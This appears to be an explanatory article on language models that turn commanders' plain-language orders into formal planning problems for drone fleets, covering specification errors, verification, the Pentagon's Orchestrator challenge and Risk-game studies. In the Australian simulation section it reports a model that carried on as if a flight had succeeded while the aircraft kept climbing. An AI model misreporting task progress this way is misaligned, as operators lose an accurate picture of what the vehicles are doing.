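# Language models that turn a commander's written intent into formal planning objectives for robot teams

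## How a written order becomes a planning problem

A commander can describe in ordinary language what a team of drones or ground robots should achieve. A large language model (a program trained on text that produces both prose and code) can then rewrite the description as a formal problem, called the specification, which sets out what a plan must achieve and what constraints it must respect. Conventional software, known as a planner or solver, uses the specification to compute assignments, schedules or routes. Many of the difficulties with this arrangement arise because military command and automated planning treat missing information differently.

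Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, desired result and limits. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *Mission Command* (2019), sets its length at roughly a brief paragraph. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person where they can, so that subordinates can resolve unclear points on the spot. The accompanying orders stress results and leave the method to subordinates, and they should not repeat standing procedures or anything the force commonly understands. Soldiers can fill those gaps because they share the writer's training, but an automated planner needs someone or something to fill them before it can start.

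### Why state goals instead of steering

Steering vehicles one by one quickly uses up a person's attention. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. DARPA, the US defence research agency, described at least one operator per vehicle as normal for military drones. Researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal figure impractical because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. Hiding the details of individual robots can reduce the workload, but operators still want those details when a robot develops a fault.

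At the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset issued tactics such as surveillance of a building, and dispatching software could pick nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 workload estimates as overload. The estimates come from two trained commanders using a purpose-built interface, so they are stronger evidence that the job is possible than that an ordinary officer could do it.

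*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account from OFFSET, describes a commander who defined the mission objectives and converted them into a mission plan, but did not directly command the swarm. A language model could take over much of that conversion, and the Pentagon has since asked for software to do this.

### Writing the plan or writing the problem

A language model can write the plan itself, assigning drone 1 to one village and drone 2 to another, or it can define the problem and leave a planner to solve it. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) calls models used in the first way "LLM-planners" and those used in the second "LLM-formalizers"; a plainer word for the second is "translators". Both uses appear in drone research. Of the 74 papers classified in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025), 34 per cent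 used a model to parse commands into structured form, and 15 per cent used one to plan for several drones.

The original argument for translation was that language models plan badly but translate well. *LLM+P* (2023), an early system of this type, relied on this argument and treated the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard language for describing actions, starting conditions and goals to a planner, as one more language to translate into. The evidence that models planned badly was strong at the time. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which GPT-4 solved 20 per cent of path-finding problems for eight agents in a map of rooms, and none in a maze.

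Newer results have badly weakened that argument. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 newly generated planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The remaining case is narrower but seems more solid. A classical planner returns only valid plans, and given enough time and memory it finds a plan if one exists. Language models guarantee neither, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate validation program and discarded the failures. This was possible because the tasks were already in PDDL; the program could not have checked plans against an order in prose. Even a model that plans superbly therefore needs a formal specification if anyone wants its plans verified before the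 drones take off. The classical planners also used less computing power, typically finishing within seconds on a single processor core, while the models needed clusters of graphics processors.

Translation gives people something to check, which is a better reason to use it than plan success, because its effect on success depends on the system and the model. Laule and colleagues tested open-weight models on 106 problems. Their translator led to workable plans for 89.6 per cent, against at most 74.5 per cent for models that planned directly, but their adaptations of earlier translation methods reached only 45.3 per cent. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a large gain from PDDL for GPT-5.4 and practically none for Gemini-3-flash, which solved about 97 per cent of the tasks either way. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) adds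 that the verifiability and scalability expected from translation do not always materialise.

If an optimising solver reports that plan P is optimal for specification S, then P is guaranteed to satisfy every constraint in S, and no other plan that satisfies them scores better on the objective in S. This guarantee does not cover whether S matches the commander's order. Laule and colleagues describe the same limit for PDDL planners, whose guarantees apply to the generated model of the task and carry over to the real task only if that model is faithful.

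### One order, line by line

A commander might give a team of six drones this order: "Search the two river villages first, stay out of the hospital's airspace, and bring every drone home with a fifth of its battery." The order contains a desired result, a priority and two limits, but not the purpose that a full statement of commander's intent would include.

Suppose the planner's map holds a launch point called "home" and five sites to search, of which A and B are the river villages. One can then write the order as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear equations and some whole-number variables, widely used for assignment and scheduling:

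```
Choose
  x[i,j]   = 1 if drone i searches site j, otherwise 0
  y[i,k,l] = 1 if drone i flies the leg from k to l, otherwise 0

Minimise
  w * (f[A] + f[B]) + F

Subject to
  (1) x[1,j] + x[2,j] + ... + x[6,j] = 1      for every site j
  (2) y[i,k,l] = 0                            for every drone i and every


leg that enters the hospital zone
  (3) legs out of home = legs back to home    for every drone i
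  (4) b[i] - energy used by i >= 0.2 * C[i]   for every drone i
```

Here f[A] and f[B] are the times when the village searches end, and F is the time when the last drone lands. Drone i takes off with charge b[i] and has battery capacity C[i]. The energy it uses is the sum of known amounts for each leg it flies and each site it searches. A working program also needs routine equations that link routes, assignments and times.

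"Search the two river villages" becomes the assignment variables x, together with line (1), which also covers the other three sites. "Stay out of the hospital's airspace" becomes line (2), a hard constraint, which is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. No acceptable plan can therefore send a drone over the hospital, however much time that would save. "Bring every drone home with a fifth of its battery" becomes lines (3) and (4), which are also hard constraints.

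The word "first" in the order is hard to formalise. Above, it is translated as w * (f[A] + f[B]), a weighted term in the objective function, which is the quantity the planner minimises or maximises. The planner can trade this term against the others, but the order doesn't give a value for the weight w. A large w makes the planner schedule the village searches earlier even if the whole mission then ends later, while a small w lets it postpone a village when that shortens the mission enough.

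The order does not contain F either. Nobody asked for a quick mission, but without a term of this kind the solver could schedule the other three sites arbitrarily late. In *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of drone-dispatch research, Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) write the general objective as a weighted sum of seven terms: mission time, energy, delay, risk, communication cost, loss of privacy and quality of service. They say the language model turns instructions into tasks, constraints and preferences and "does not replace the optimization model". The river-villages order supplies none of the seven weights, so somebody still has to set them.

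Other omissions are more ordinary:

- The phrase "the two river villages" needs grounding, which means linking words in the order to particular robots, places and objects the planner knows. That is easy if exactly two villages on the map lie by the river, and a guess if three do.
- "First" implies that other sites come afterwards. The order does not name them.
- "Search" comes with no height, camera or required coverage. Line (1) assumes that one drone per site is enough.
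- The hospital's airspace has no radius and no ceiling.
- "A fifth of its battery" could mean a fifth of capacity, as in line (4), or a fifth of the charge at takeoff. For a drone that leaves with 60 per cent, the reserve is 20 per cent of capacity on one reading and 12 per cent on the other.

The order also doesn't specify which requirement to relax if no plan can meet them all. In that case, a solver will report that the problem is infeasible and stop. A human subordinate would fall back on the purpose of the operation, which the U.S. Army manual calls for in the intent so that people can act without further orders when events depart from the plan. If the commander had added "to find anyone cut off by the flood before dark", a reader could at least argue about whether to skip a distant site or use some of the battery reserve.

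The same order looks different in other formal targets. A PDDL problem would list the drones at home as the starting condition, and the searched sites and returned drones as the goal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses conditions on the order of events, such as "never", "eventually" and "until". It would suit the hospital rule ("never inside the zone") and a strict version of "first" ("no search of another site until both villages are done"). A typed plan has a fixed format, so software can check its actions and fields against what is permitted. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-fleet system in which the model fills in a tree of actions, such as "move these robots to these goals", which run in sequence or in parallel. This is closer to using the model as the planner, because the model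 proposes the robots and destinations, although it leaves the paths to conventional software.

### How the translation goes wrong

A structural error is output that breaks the required format or will not run. If the model uses an undefined variable, `battery_left`, in line (4), the solver stops with an error message, and the model or a programmer can try again.

A semantic error is output that is well formed and runs but describes a different problem from the one ordered. Suppose the order requires every drone to land with a fifth of its battery capacity, but the model applies the rule to the fleet's combined capacity. The program runs without an error message, but one drone may now land almost empty if the others have charge to spare. *LLM+P* prints a PDDL file written by GPT-4 that contains an error of each kind. The file uses an invented predicate (a named property or relation), which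 a planner would normally reject. It also omits the fact that a certain block started on the table, which can go unnoticed.

People make semantic errors too. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), where F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. The expert must add (¬office) U kitchen to exclude that route, which means the robot may not be in the office until it has been in the kitchen.

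Silent resolution occurs when a model picks one reading of an ambiguous order without reporting the choice. The cost term for "first" would be an example if a model had written it and shown the commander only the resulting routes. A stricter reading of "first" is a hard constraint that no drone may start on a third site until both village searches have ended, which can produce a different plan. Both readings are reasonable, so choosing one is not a semantic error like the fleet-wide battery rule, which no fair reading of "every drone" supports. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example from programming. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can mean keeping one 2 or dropping both, and a typical model response keeps one without mentioning the alternative. Menghi and colleagues collected 441 real-world mission requirements for robots and found most of them ambiguous.

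### Checking the plan and checking the specification

Software can check a plan against every constraint in a specification, adding up each drone's energy and reporting any violation. Engineers can also add guards, which are fixed rules in ordinary software that block or alter a plan before robots act on it. For example, a guard might reject any waypoint inside the hospital zone, regardless of the model's output. But guards cover only the rules that someone thought to write down. Tuzov and colleagues treat a plan's structure, meaning, physical feasibility and completion as separate questions, and even a plan in a typed format can succeed on one and fail on another.

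Checking the specification against the intent is harder because only the specification is formal, and solver feedback no longer helps. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes how parse errors, crashes and failed runs give a model plenty to correct, but this feedback disappears once a wrong specification runs. With the fleet-wide battery rule, the solver would correctly report an optimal plan for the wrong specification.

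Lahiri holds that only the user can finally settle whether a specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) goes further and treats this limit as inherent to the problem, since only users know their intent. That is probably a little too strong for a military order. The Army manual expects soldiers two levels down to understand the commander's intent, so a staff officer could catch the battery mistake. The weight on "first" is harder to check, and the person who wrote the word may have to settle it.

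Few commanders read mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), so back-translation turns the formal specification back into ordinary language that they can compare with the order. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) presents a tool in which the model that writes the plain-English version never sees the original requirement, so it cannot simply repeat it. The faulty battery rule would come back as something like "the drones together must land with a fifth of their combined battery", and a commander would have a fair chance of noticing the error.

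Armies have long done something similar by hand. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant let William Sherman carry out his part of the campaign in his own way, but asked for his plan of operations as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with the plan and his own statement of what Grant wanted, so Grant could compare both with what he had meant.

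## Defence programmes for commanding drone fleets in plain language

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software that would turn a commander's plain-language intent into coordinated action by a mixed fleet of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a drone organisation under Special Operations Command. According to DIU (2026), up to $100 million is available for this "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", which must turn voice, text or touch input into commands that vehicles from any maker can execute.

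The military had tried commanding groups of robots before. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes a Navy event in which about a dozen autonomous boats performed very simple manoeuvres, and another in which the movements were choreographed. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to buy thousands of small drones quickly, missed a delivery goal, and buying more drones does not solve the shortage of people to fly them.

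### What the Orchestrator has to do

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, wants troops to command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without clicking through menus or programming behaviours. These four elements correspond fairly closely to the parts of a formal planning problem. Desired effects become goals, constraints become hard constraints, timing becomes deadlines or an order of events, and priorities usually become weights in the objective function. Priorities, such as "first" in the river-villages order, are probably the hardest to translate.

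Donovan also wants the human to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". A map of vehicles and routes can show what the system is doing. Explaining why is harder, because two different objectives can produce identical routes until something unexpected happens. When it does, an operator who has seen only the routes would have no basis for predicting what the fleet will do next.

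Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes sample commands from DIU's guidance to companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is easy to translate because it names the vehicles and a standard formation, so only details such as spacing and heading have to come from elsewhere. Another sample tells the vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking", with the exception "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is much harder to translate because it doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do once one has crossed the line.

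The guidance also requires the software to work when communications are intermittent, and warns that it may eventually have to run without the cloud. The display must give operators a realistic picture of which vehicles they can reach and what the others will do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Breaking Defense expects the software to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. This makes the first translation of the commander's intent more important, because if jamming cuts the link after launch, the fleet will keep pursuing whatever objective the software wrote down and the commander can't correct it.

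DIU organised the challenge as a series of sprints, and any company that failed to complete one dropped out. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and applications closed after twelve days. Those selected had to be ready to begin testing within ten days of being notified. DIU planned to complete the increasingly difficult stages in six months and move the successful companies straight into follow-on contracts.

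### Who took part

Most of what is publicly known about the competitors comes from Bloomberg, which relied largely on anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the two companies expected to work on the whole project.

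OpenAI had a smaller role, as a partner in two bids that the Pentagon selected. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions. It would not be involved in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or exercising targeting authority. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles, led one of the bids. Its submission, which Bloomberg's reporters saw, placed OpenAI's technology in an element called "mission control".

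Anthropic also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it. *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, describes the company's proposal. It went further than OpenAI's by having Anthropic's Claude model coordinate the fleet as well as translate the commander's intent. Claude would not do autonomous targeting or make weapons decisions, and a human could monitor and stop the system. Anthropic also proposed a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

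Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to support "fully autonomous weapons", for which it considers current AI too unreliable. One of Bloomberg's sources said the company did not think the drone project conflicted with this position. Bloomberg could not establish why the bid failed. At the end of February, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported the selection of OpenAI's partners, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The order is therefore unlikely to be the reason, though the dispute behind it may have contributed.

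OpenAI would limit its role to translation, while Anthropic was willing to include coordination but not targeting. The difference matters because the challenge goes beyond moving vehicles. Its five phases start with software and progress to real vehicles. The later phases include "target-related awareness and sharing", and the last is "launch to termination".

### Can translation be kept apart from operation?

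According to DroneDJ, several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that it would be critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep humans in the loop. They worried that language models make errors and invent things. The worry is reasonable, but if the translation sets the objective, a model limited to translation still determines much of what the swarm will do.

Separating translation from control has practical advantages. A model that only writes a specification has no direct connection to a drone's motors or weapons. Its mistakes must pass through a planner, any guards that engineers have added, and perhaps a human before a vehicle moves. A guard that forbids weapon release without human approval, for example, still works if the specification is wrong. A model that steers the swarm can make a mistake at any moment of the flight, with immediate effect. Translation also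 leaves a record, so if something goes wrong, investigators can compare the order with the specification, which is much easier than checking thousands of small control decisions.

The case against is that the planner will pursue whatever objective the model writes. In the Line Bravo order, someone or something has to decide whether "threat" covers an unarmed truck, and whether the vehicles should report a crossing, follow the intruder or attack. If the model makes those decisions, it has shaped the use of force without operating a drone. For example, if it defines a threat as any vehicle moving towards the line, separate targeting software could apply that definition exactly, and OpenAI's technology would have stayed within the reported limit on its role.

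Both arguments seem right about different things. A translation-only rule usefully restricts what the model can touch, but does much less to restrict its influence on the outcome, which depends on how much the order leaves open. The Line Bravo order leaves a great deal to decide, unlike "echelon left", which leaves very little. Donovan's four categories, especially effects and priorities, suggest that the Pentagon wants to give more orders like Line Bravo.

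Engineers could reduce this influence by limiting the model to responses and definitions of "threat" that commanders have already approved. That would make the software safer but less able to handle orders nobody anticipated, and handling such orders is a large part of the reason for using a language model. The software could also read the translated order back to the commander while the link still works.

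The phrase "digital instructions" is also ambiguous. It could mean a formal specification for a planner or direct commands to individual vehicles. If it means direct commands, translating would differ very little from operating the vehicles, because the model's output would control their movements without a planner in between.

### Results as of December 2026

Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) covers an update given on 19 November 2026 by the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Defense Department. It reports that the department had "advanced" the programme and had evaluated technologies that let operators task, manage and understand autonomous systems on different platforms. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who helps lead the Pentagon's drone effort, said the work was producing capabilities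 that reduce operators' workload. The update contains no figures to support this, and no winners or scores. The department promised to publish results when the challenge is complete, which would have been in the summer on the original six-month schedule.

The institutions around the programme have moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo from Strasiser and Owen West, who are leading the creation of a new drone warfare command. They want the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to nominate its commander by 7 January. The milestones in the article cover matters such as legal authorities and robotics careers, and none concerns the Orchestrator. The new command is a plausible customer for the software because Strasiser has a role in both.

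The challenge has therefore produced no translation error rate. Even a list of companies that completed every sprint would be a poor substitute, because a team can pass a demonstration if its operators learn which phrasings work. A useful result would include how many orders the testers gave, who wrote them, how often the software's version differed from what the writer meant, and how many of those differences people caught before the vehicles moved. Research groups have published error rates for their own systems, including one for a fleet of twenty simulated robots.

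### An Australian study in simulation

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group has published some results from a much simpler task. Crase, Pywell and Rosser (2025), in *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems*, gave language models written instructions for a single simulated aircraft. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and open models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Google. The aircraft flew in a simulator for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The models could run their own code through a tool called Open Interpreter.

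The models worked without a separate planner, writing Python programs that connected to the aircraft, launched it, sent it to waypoints and brought it home. A typical instruction was to climb to 20 metres, fly 100 metres north, then return and land. Harder instructions, such as flying in a circle of radius 100 metres or flying 1 kilometre "towards Sydney", needed some calculation or outside knowledge.

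The models could generally write code for these tasks, but not consistently at the first attempt. In one failure, the aircraft kept climbing while the model proceeded as if the aircraft had flown north and completed every stage of the mission. The Orchestrator guidance warns about this "false assumption of control", but here the software made the assumption. Once a model detected the failure or a user pointed it out, the model quickly revised its code, and later attempts often succeeded.

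Crase and colleagues do not report how many flights they ran or how many failed, so the study gives no error rate either. GPT-4o is also well behind current models at writing code. The comparison between models may hold true for longer. Models small enough to run on a computer aboard the aircraft were generally less capable than the leading ones. That is a problem for a programme that may have to work without the cloud, although the researchers expect small models to improve.

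Their proposed safeguard is to fly every mission in the simulator first. Switching from the simulated aircraft to the real one can be as simple as changing a network address, so the same laptop could rehearse a new task even while the real aircraft is in the air. A rehearsal would have exposed the endless climb immediately, but it would be less useful for catching a mistaken objective. One of the paper's examples is a 100-kilometre flight along a coast to look for sharks. A simulated aircraft could follow the coastline correctly but fly too high for its camera to make out a shark, and the rehearsal would look like a success unless someone checked the height.

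Crase and colleagues also favour a different division of labour from the one Bloomberg's sources wanted. They suggest that models now write code well enough to do without middleware, the intermediate software that gives a model a limited set of commands. Removing it gives the model more freedom to handle unusual tasks, but also removes a convenient place for safeguards.

### Voice control for combat vehicles

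Some voice-control software is already closer to military use. On 7 October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank, and a smaller company, Primordial Labs, announced a "master teaming agreement". Primordial Labs (2026) says the agreement is to bring natural-language control to ground combat vehicles. *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* (Singsit, 2026) describes it more cautiously, as an agreement to "explore" the technology. The product is Anura, voice software that works offline, according to *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* (Szondy, 2026).

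The fullest account is *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* ("Hi Abrams, smash the enemy tank"), a Polish article by Łysoń (2026). It describes Anura, which a soldier could use to change radio networks, select a camera, prepare a report or send out a robot. The candidate vehicles are the Abrams, the Stryker troop carrier and the future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. Crews are shrinking, from four to three in the next Abrams and from three to two in the XM30, while they have more cameras, radios and drones to look after.

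Primordial has tested Anura with several types of small drone, in one case without GPS and on a computer a soldier carried. At least 8,000 licences were available for experiments in 2025, and two Army divisions took part. This is considerable exposure to ordinary users, but the number of licences does not measure how often Anura misunderstood an order.

The published examples are also more explicit than the orders Donovan has in mind. In one, a soldier tells a robot to follow vehicle seven from the south-east at a distance of 50 metres. The soldier has already chosen the robot, position and distance, so the software has no priorities to weigh. The order is still somewhat ambiguous, because if vehicle seven turns and drives south-east, a robot that stays to the south-east will end up in front of it.

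Anura will not initially be used to fire weapons or directly operate fire-control systems. In separate work, the US Army wants vehicles to manoeuvre by themselves on spoken orders. Łysoń lists requirements that include driving cross-country at about 32 kilometres an hour, withdrawing to rally points, changing position after firing and controlling the turret's position. The Army rated language processing and autonomous movement separately at technology readiness level 6, meaning each has worked in a demonstration under relevant conditions, but neither rating covers turning a soldier's words into the right manoeuvre.

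## Strategy descriptions from a board game turned into goals and constraints

Researchers at Georgia Tech have used the board game Risk to measure how often software misreads a player's strategy. The Pentagon's challenge has not yet produced a comparable measurement for commanders. Their paper, *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023), represents commander's intent as a set of goals, which a player can want more or less strongly, and constraints. The goals correspond roughly to cost terms and the constraints to hard constraints. The scheme has no separate place for the purpose of the operation, which the U.S. Army manual includes in commander's intent.

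### What the players supplied

In Risk, players place troops on a map and try to conquer all of it. The researchers used a map with 21 territories, or "countries", on five continents named after colours. They recruited 230 people online, quizzed them on the rules and showed them maps on which two opponents had already placed their troops. For each map, a player placed 14 troops, filled in a form about the strategy behind the placement, and then described the strategy in ordinary language. This produced 1,053 examples, with descriptions averaging 99 words.

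On the form, players scored six goals from -100 (completely detrimental to the strategy) to 100 (essential):

- surround enemy territories
- occupy as many countries as possible
- keep troops close together
- maximise battles
- fortify the borders of continents they control
- fight opponents one at a time

They also chose three to eight constraints, each made by adding a continent or a number to one of nine templates, such as "I must have troops on (continent)". The templates allow 190 possible constraints.

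Turning a strategy description into constraints can be difficult, even in the researchers' own worked example. A player put all 14 troops on the Purple continent, with seven in one country, five in a second and two in a third. The player planned to avoid Red for now and felt unbeatable on Purple with seven troops in one country. The suggested constraints are to have troops on Purple, to have none on Red, and to "place at least 7 troops to effectively defend a country". A solver that applied the last constraint to every occupied country would reject the player's own placement.

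### How the model chooses

The translator is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It takes the description and the troop placements as input. It chooses from fixed options rather than writing text, so it can't invent a type of goal or constraint, although it can choose the wrong one.

For each goal, the model picks one of five 40-point bands that divide the 200-point scale. It also has eight slots for constraints, and it either puts one of the possible constraints in each slot or leaves it empty.

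The slots create a problem for training because players listed their constraints in no particular order. Suppose the correct answer is A, B, C and an empty slot, and the model returns C, an empty slot, B and D. A slot-by-slot comparison would mark all four as wrong, although the model found B and C and correctly left one slot empty. An ordinary loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, would therefore penalise the model for correct answers that are in a different order.

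Tambwekar and colleagues used a loss function that ignores order. It finds the pairing of predictions and correct answers that gives the lowest error, using a standard matching method called the Hungarian algorithm, and calculates the loss for that pairing. They phased it in gradually:

```
loss = T * (loss in the listed order) + (1 - T) * (loss in the best order)
```

T falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the order of the list matters at first and then stops mattering.

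The researchers also generated 4,000 artificial examples from templates because they had only a thousand real ones. With this and other improvements, accuracy on constraints rose from 62.6 to 68.2 per cent in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on examples left out of its training. Accuracy on goals rose only from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent.

### The test against people and ChatGPT

The main test used 30 examples kept out of training. The researchers paid 114 people recruited online to read three descriptions each, with the troop placements, and fill in the form as they thought the player had. Two graders removed inadequate responses, leaving 270. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received the same information in a prompt of about 1,000 words. The researchers told it about structural errors (too many constraints or a made-up constraint type) but not about semantic ones.

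| Translator | Correct goals out of 6 | Correct constraints out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human interpreters | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The fine-tuned model's lead over both people and ChatGPT was statistically significant for both goals and constraints. It still got more than half of the goals wrong, although picking goal bands at random would score 1.2 out of six. The constraint scores are probably less impressive than they look. Players gave 5.62 constraints on average, so the score out of eight seems to include credit for slots correctly left empty. If so, a translator that returned no constraints would score about 2.4.

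The comparison also favoured the fine-tuned model because it had trained on about a thousand examples from the same group of players, while the human interpreters and ChatGPT saw one worked example. For instance, players tended to give high scores to keeping troops together and to maximising battles, a habit the model could learn from its training data but the others had no way of knowing. Some of the model's advantage therefore probably comes from having learned how players fill in the form, rather than from understanding the descriptions better.

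### Whose answer is correct?

A constraint such as "no troops on Red" often appears almost word for word in the description. The strength of a goal usually doesn't, so the reader has to infer it from tone and emphasis. Tambwekar and colleagues suggest that players also used the scale differently, so that one player might have chosen 60 for the same preference that another rated 90. This would explain why their improvements helped so little with goals.

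The bands make this problem worse. A translator that gives 65 instead of 55 is marked wrong because the two scores fall in different bands, but one that gives 65 instead of 100 is marked right because those scores share a band. If a planner used these scores as weights in its objective function, some of the "errors" would hardly affect the plan, and some of the "correct" answers might change it considerably.

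The study treats the player's own form as the correct answer, and human interpreters matched it on fewer than a third of the goals. The interpreters may have been careless or inexperienced, in which case a staff officer or a better model could do much better. The descriptions also may not contain the information, in which case no reader could recover it. Both explanations seem partly right, but the study can't separate them. Asking players to fill in the same form again a week later would be one way to do so. If their own scores often changed bands, no one could achieve a perfect translation score.

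"Better than the average human" is therefore a weak standard for this task. Agreement among several outside readers would also be an unsafe way to certify the strength of a goal, because they could all settle on a number the commander never had in mind. Constraints are more promising, because a reader can at least point to the words that support them.

### Differences from a real order

Several features of the study probably made translation easier than it would be in the field. Players wrote their descriptions after filling in the form, and the instructions encouraged them to mention their goals and constraints. The researchers acknowledge that this may have led players to copy the form's wording. The researchers also edited inconsistent responses, for example by adding a constraint to the form if the description clearly mentioned it.

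The translators also saw where the player had put the troops. In the river-villages example, the model would see which drones the commander had already sent to which villages, so much of the planning would already be done. Removing the placements lowered the fine-tuned model's scores by about three percentage points on constraints and one on goals, so they helped less than one might expect.

The form could not express everything players wrote. One player hoped the two opponents would fight each other over Yellow and Blue, but kept all the troops together on Green in case they didn't. None of the six goals or nine templates can express that contingency, although commander's intent is meant to cover such cases.

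Finally, nobody ran a planner on the resulting goals and constraints, so we can't tell from the average of 5.53 correct constraints how often the plan would have satisfied the player. Missing "at least two countries" may do no harm if any sensible plan occupies three, but a plan made without "no troops on Red" could ruin the strategy.

### The same descriptions with newer models

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform. No one appears to have published a re-run of the 30-example test with a newer model. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-5.1, but has them play Risk themselves.

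The closest follow-up, *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same laboratory. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, on the same 1,053 descriptions and, unlike the original study, ran a planner. The language model breaks a description into pairs of an intent ("reinforce a border") and a constraint ("place 5 troops on Territory A"). A search program then considers only the moves that satisfy the constraints. These constraints are much closer to finished plans than those in the original study.

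The researchers scored troop placements instead of goals and constraints. They measured how far troops would have to move to turn the software's placement into the player's, so lower scores are better. GPT-5.2 scored 0.58 when it placed the troops directly and 0.54 with the new method. The older GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the new method, at 0.51. A rival method that translated the description into a formal optimisation problem had the worst score, 1.08, with GPT-5.2. One likely reason is that many placements satisfy the same description, and nothing steers a solver toward the one a person would choose.

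In a side experiment that came closer to completing the original study, a small model chose the constraints and set the weights on the six goals, and a solver then found the best placement. The resulting placements were 62.8 per cent accurate when compared with the players' own. This figure reflects translation errors, but also the possibility that six weighted goals may not capture how people place troops.

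After inspecting 100 examples by hand, Alrashedy and colleagues blamed most errors on ambiguous descriptions or underspecified goals. This may understate the models' own mistakes. In one example of "vague input", a player wanted one country on each of three continents, positioned to attack Purple from two other continents. The player chose Red_B, Blue_C and a country on Purple itself. The software chose the right continents but put troops in Red_C and Blue_A. On this map, Red_B and Blue_C are the only countries on their continents that connect directly to Purple, so the description was clearer than it looked if read alongside the map.

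The researchers also asked 18 players to rate the system in games. Players rated it significantly higher when it followed their stated strategy than when it ignored that strategy and played only to win, or when it deliberately opposed it. But they did not reliably rate the version that ignored their strategy above the one that opposed it. With so few players this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can notice that a plan departs from what they wanted without being able to tell by how much.

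### Commanding simulated battles

Two systems from 2024 turn a commander's guidance in a simulated battle into something close to a typed plan, but neither produces goals and constraints for a separate planner.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to write "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans. The work, from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The model receives the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. It returns a structured file with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit, either to advance to a point while fighting anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy. Each unit follows its command for the whole battle.

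The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times, recording the game score and the losses on both sides. The best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert who controlled the units throughout the battle, but COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods.

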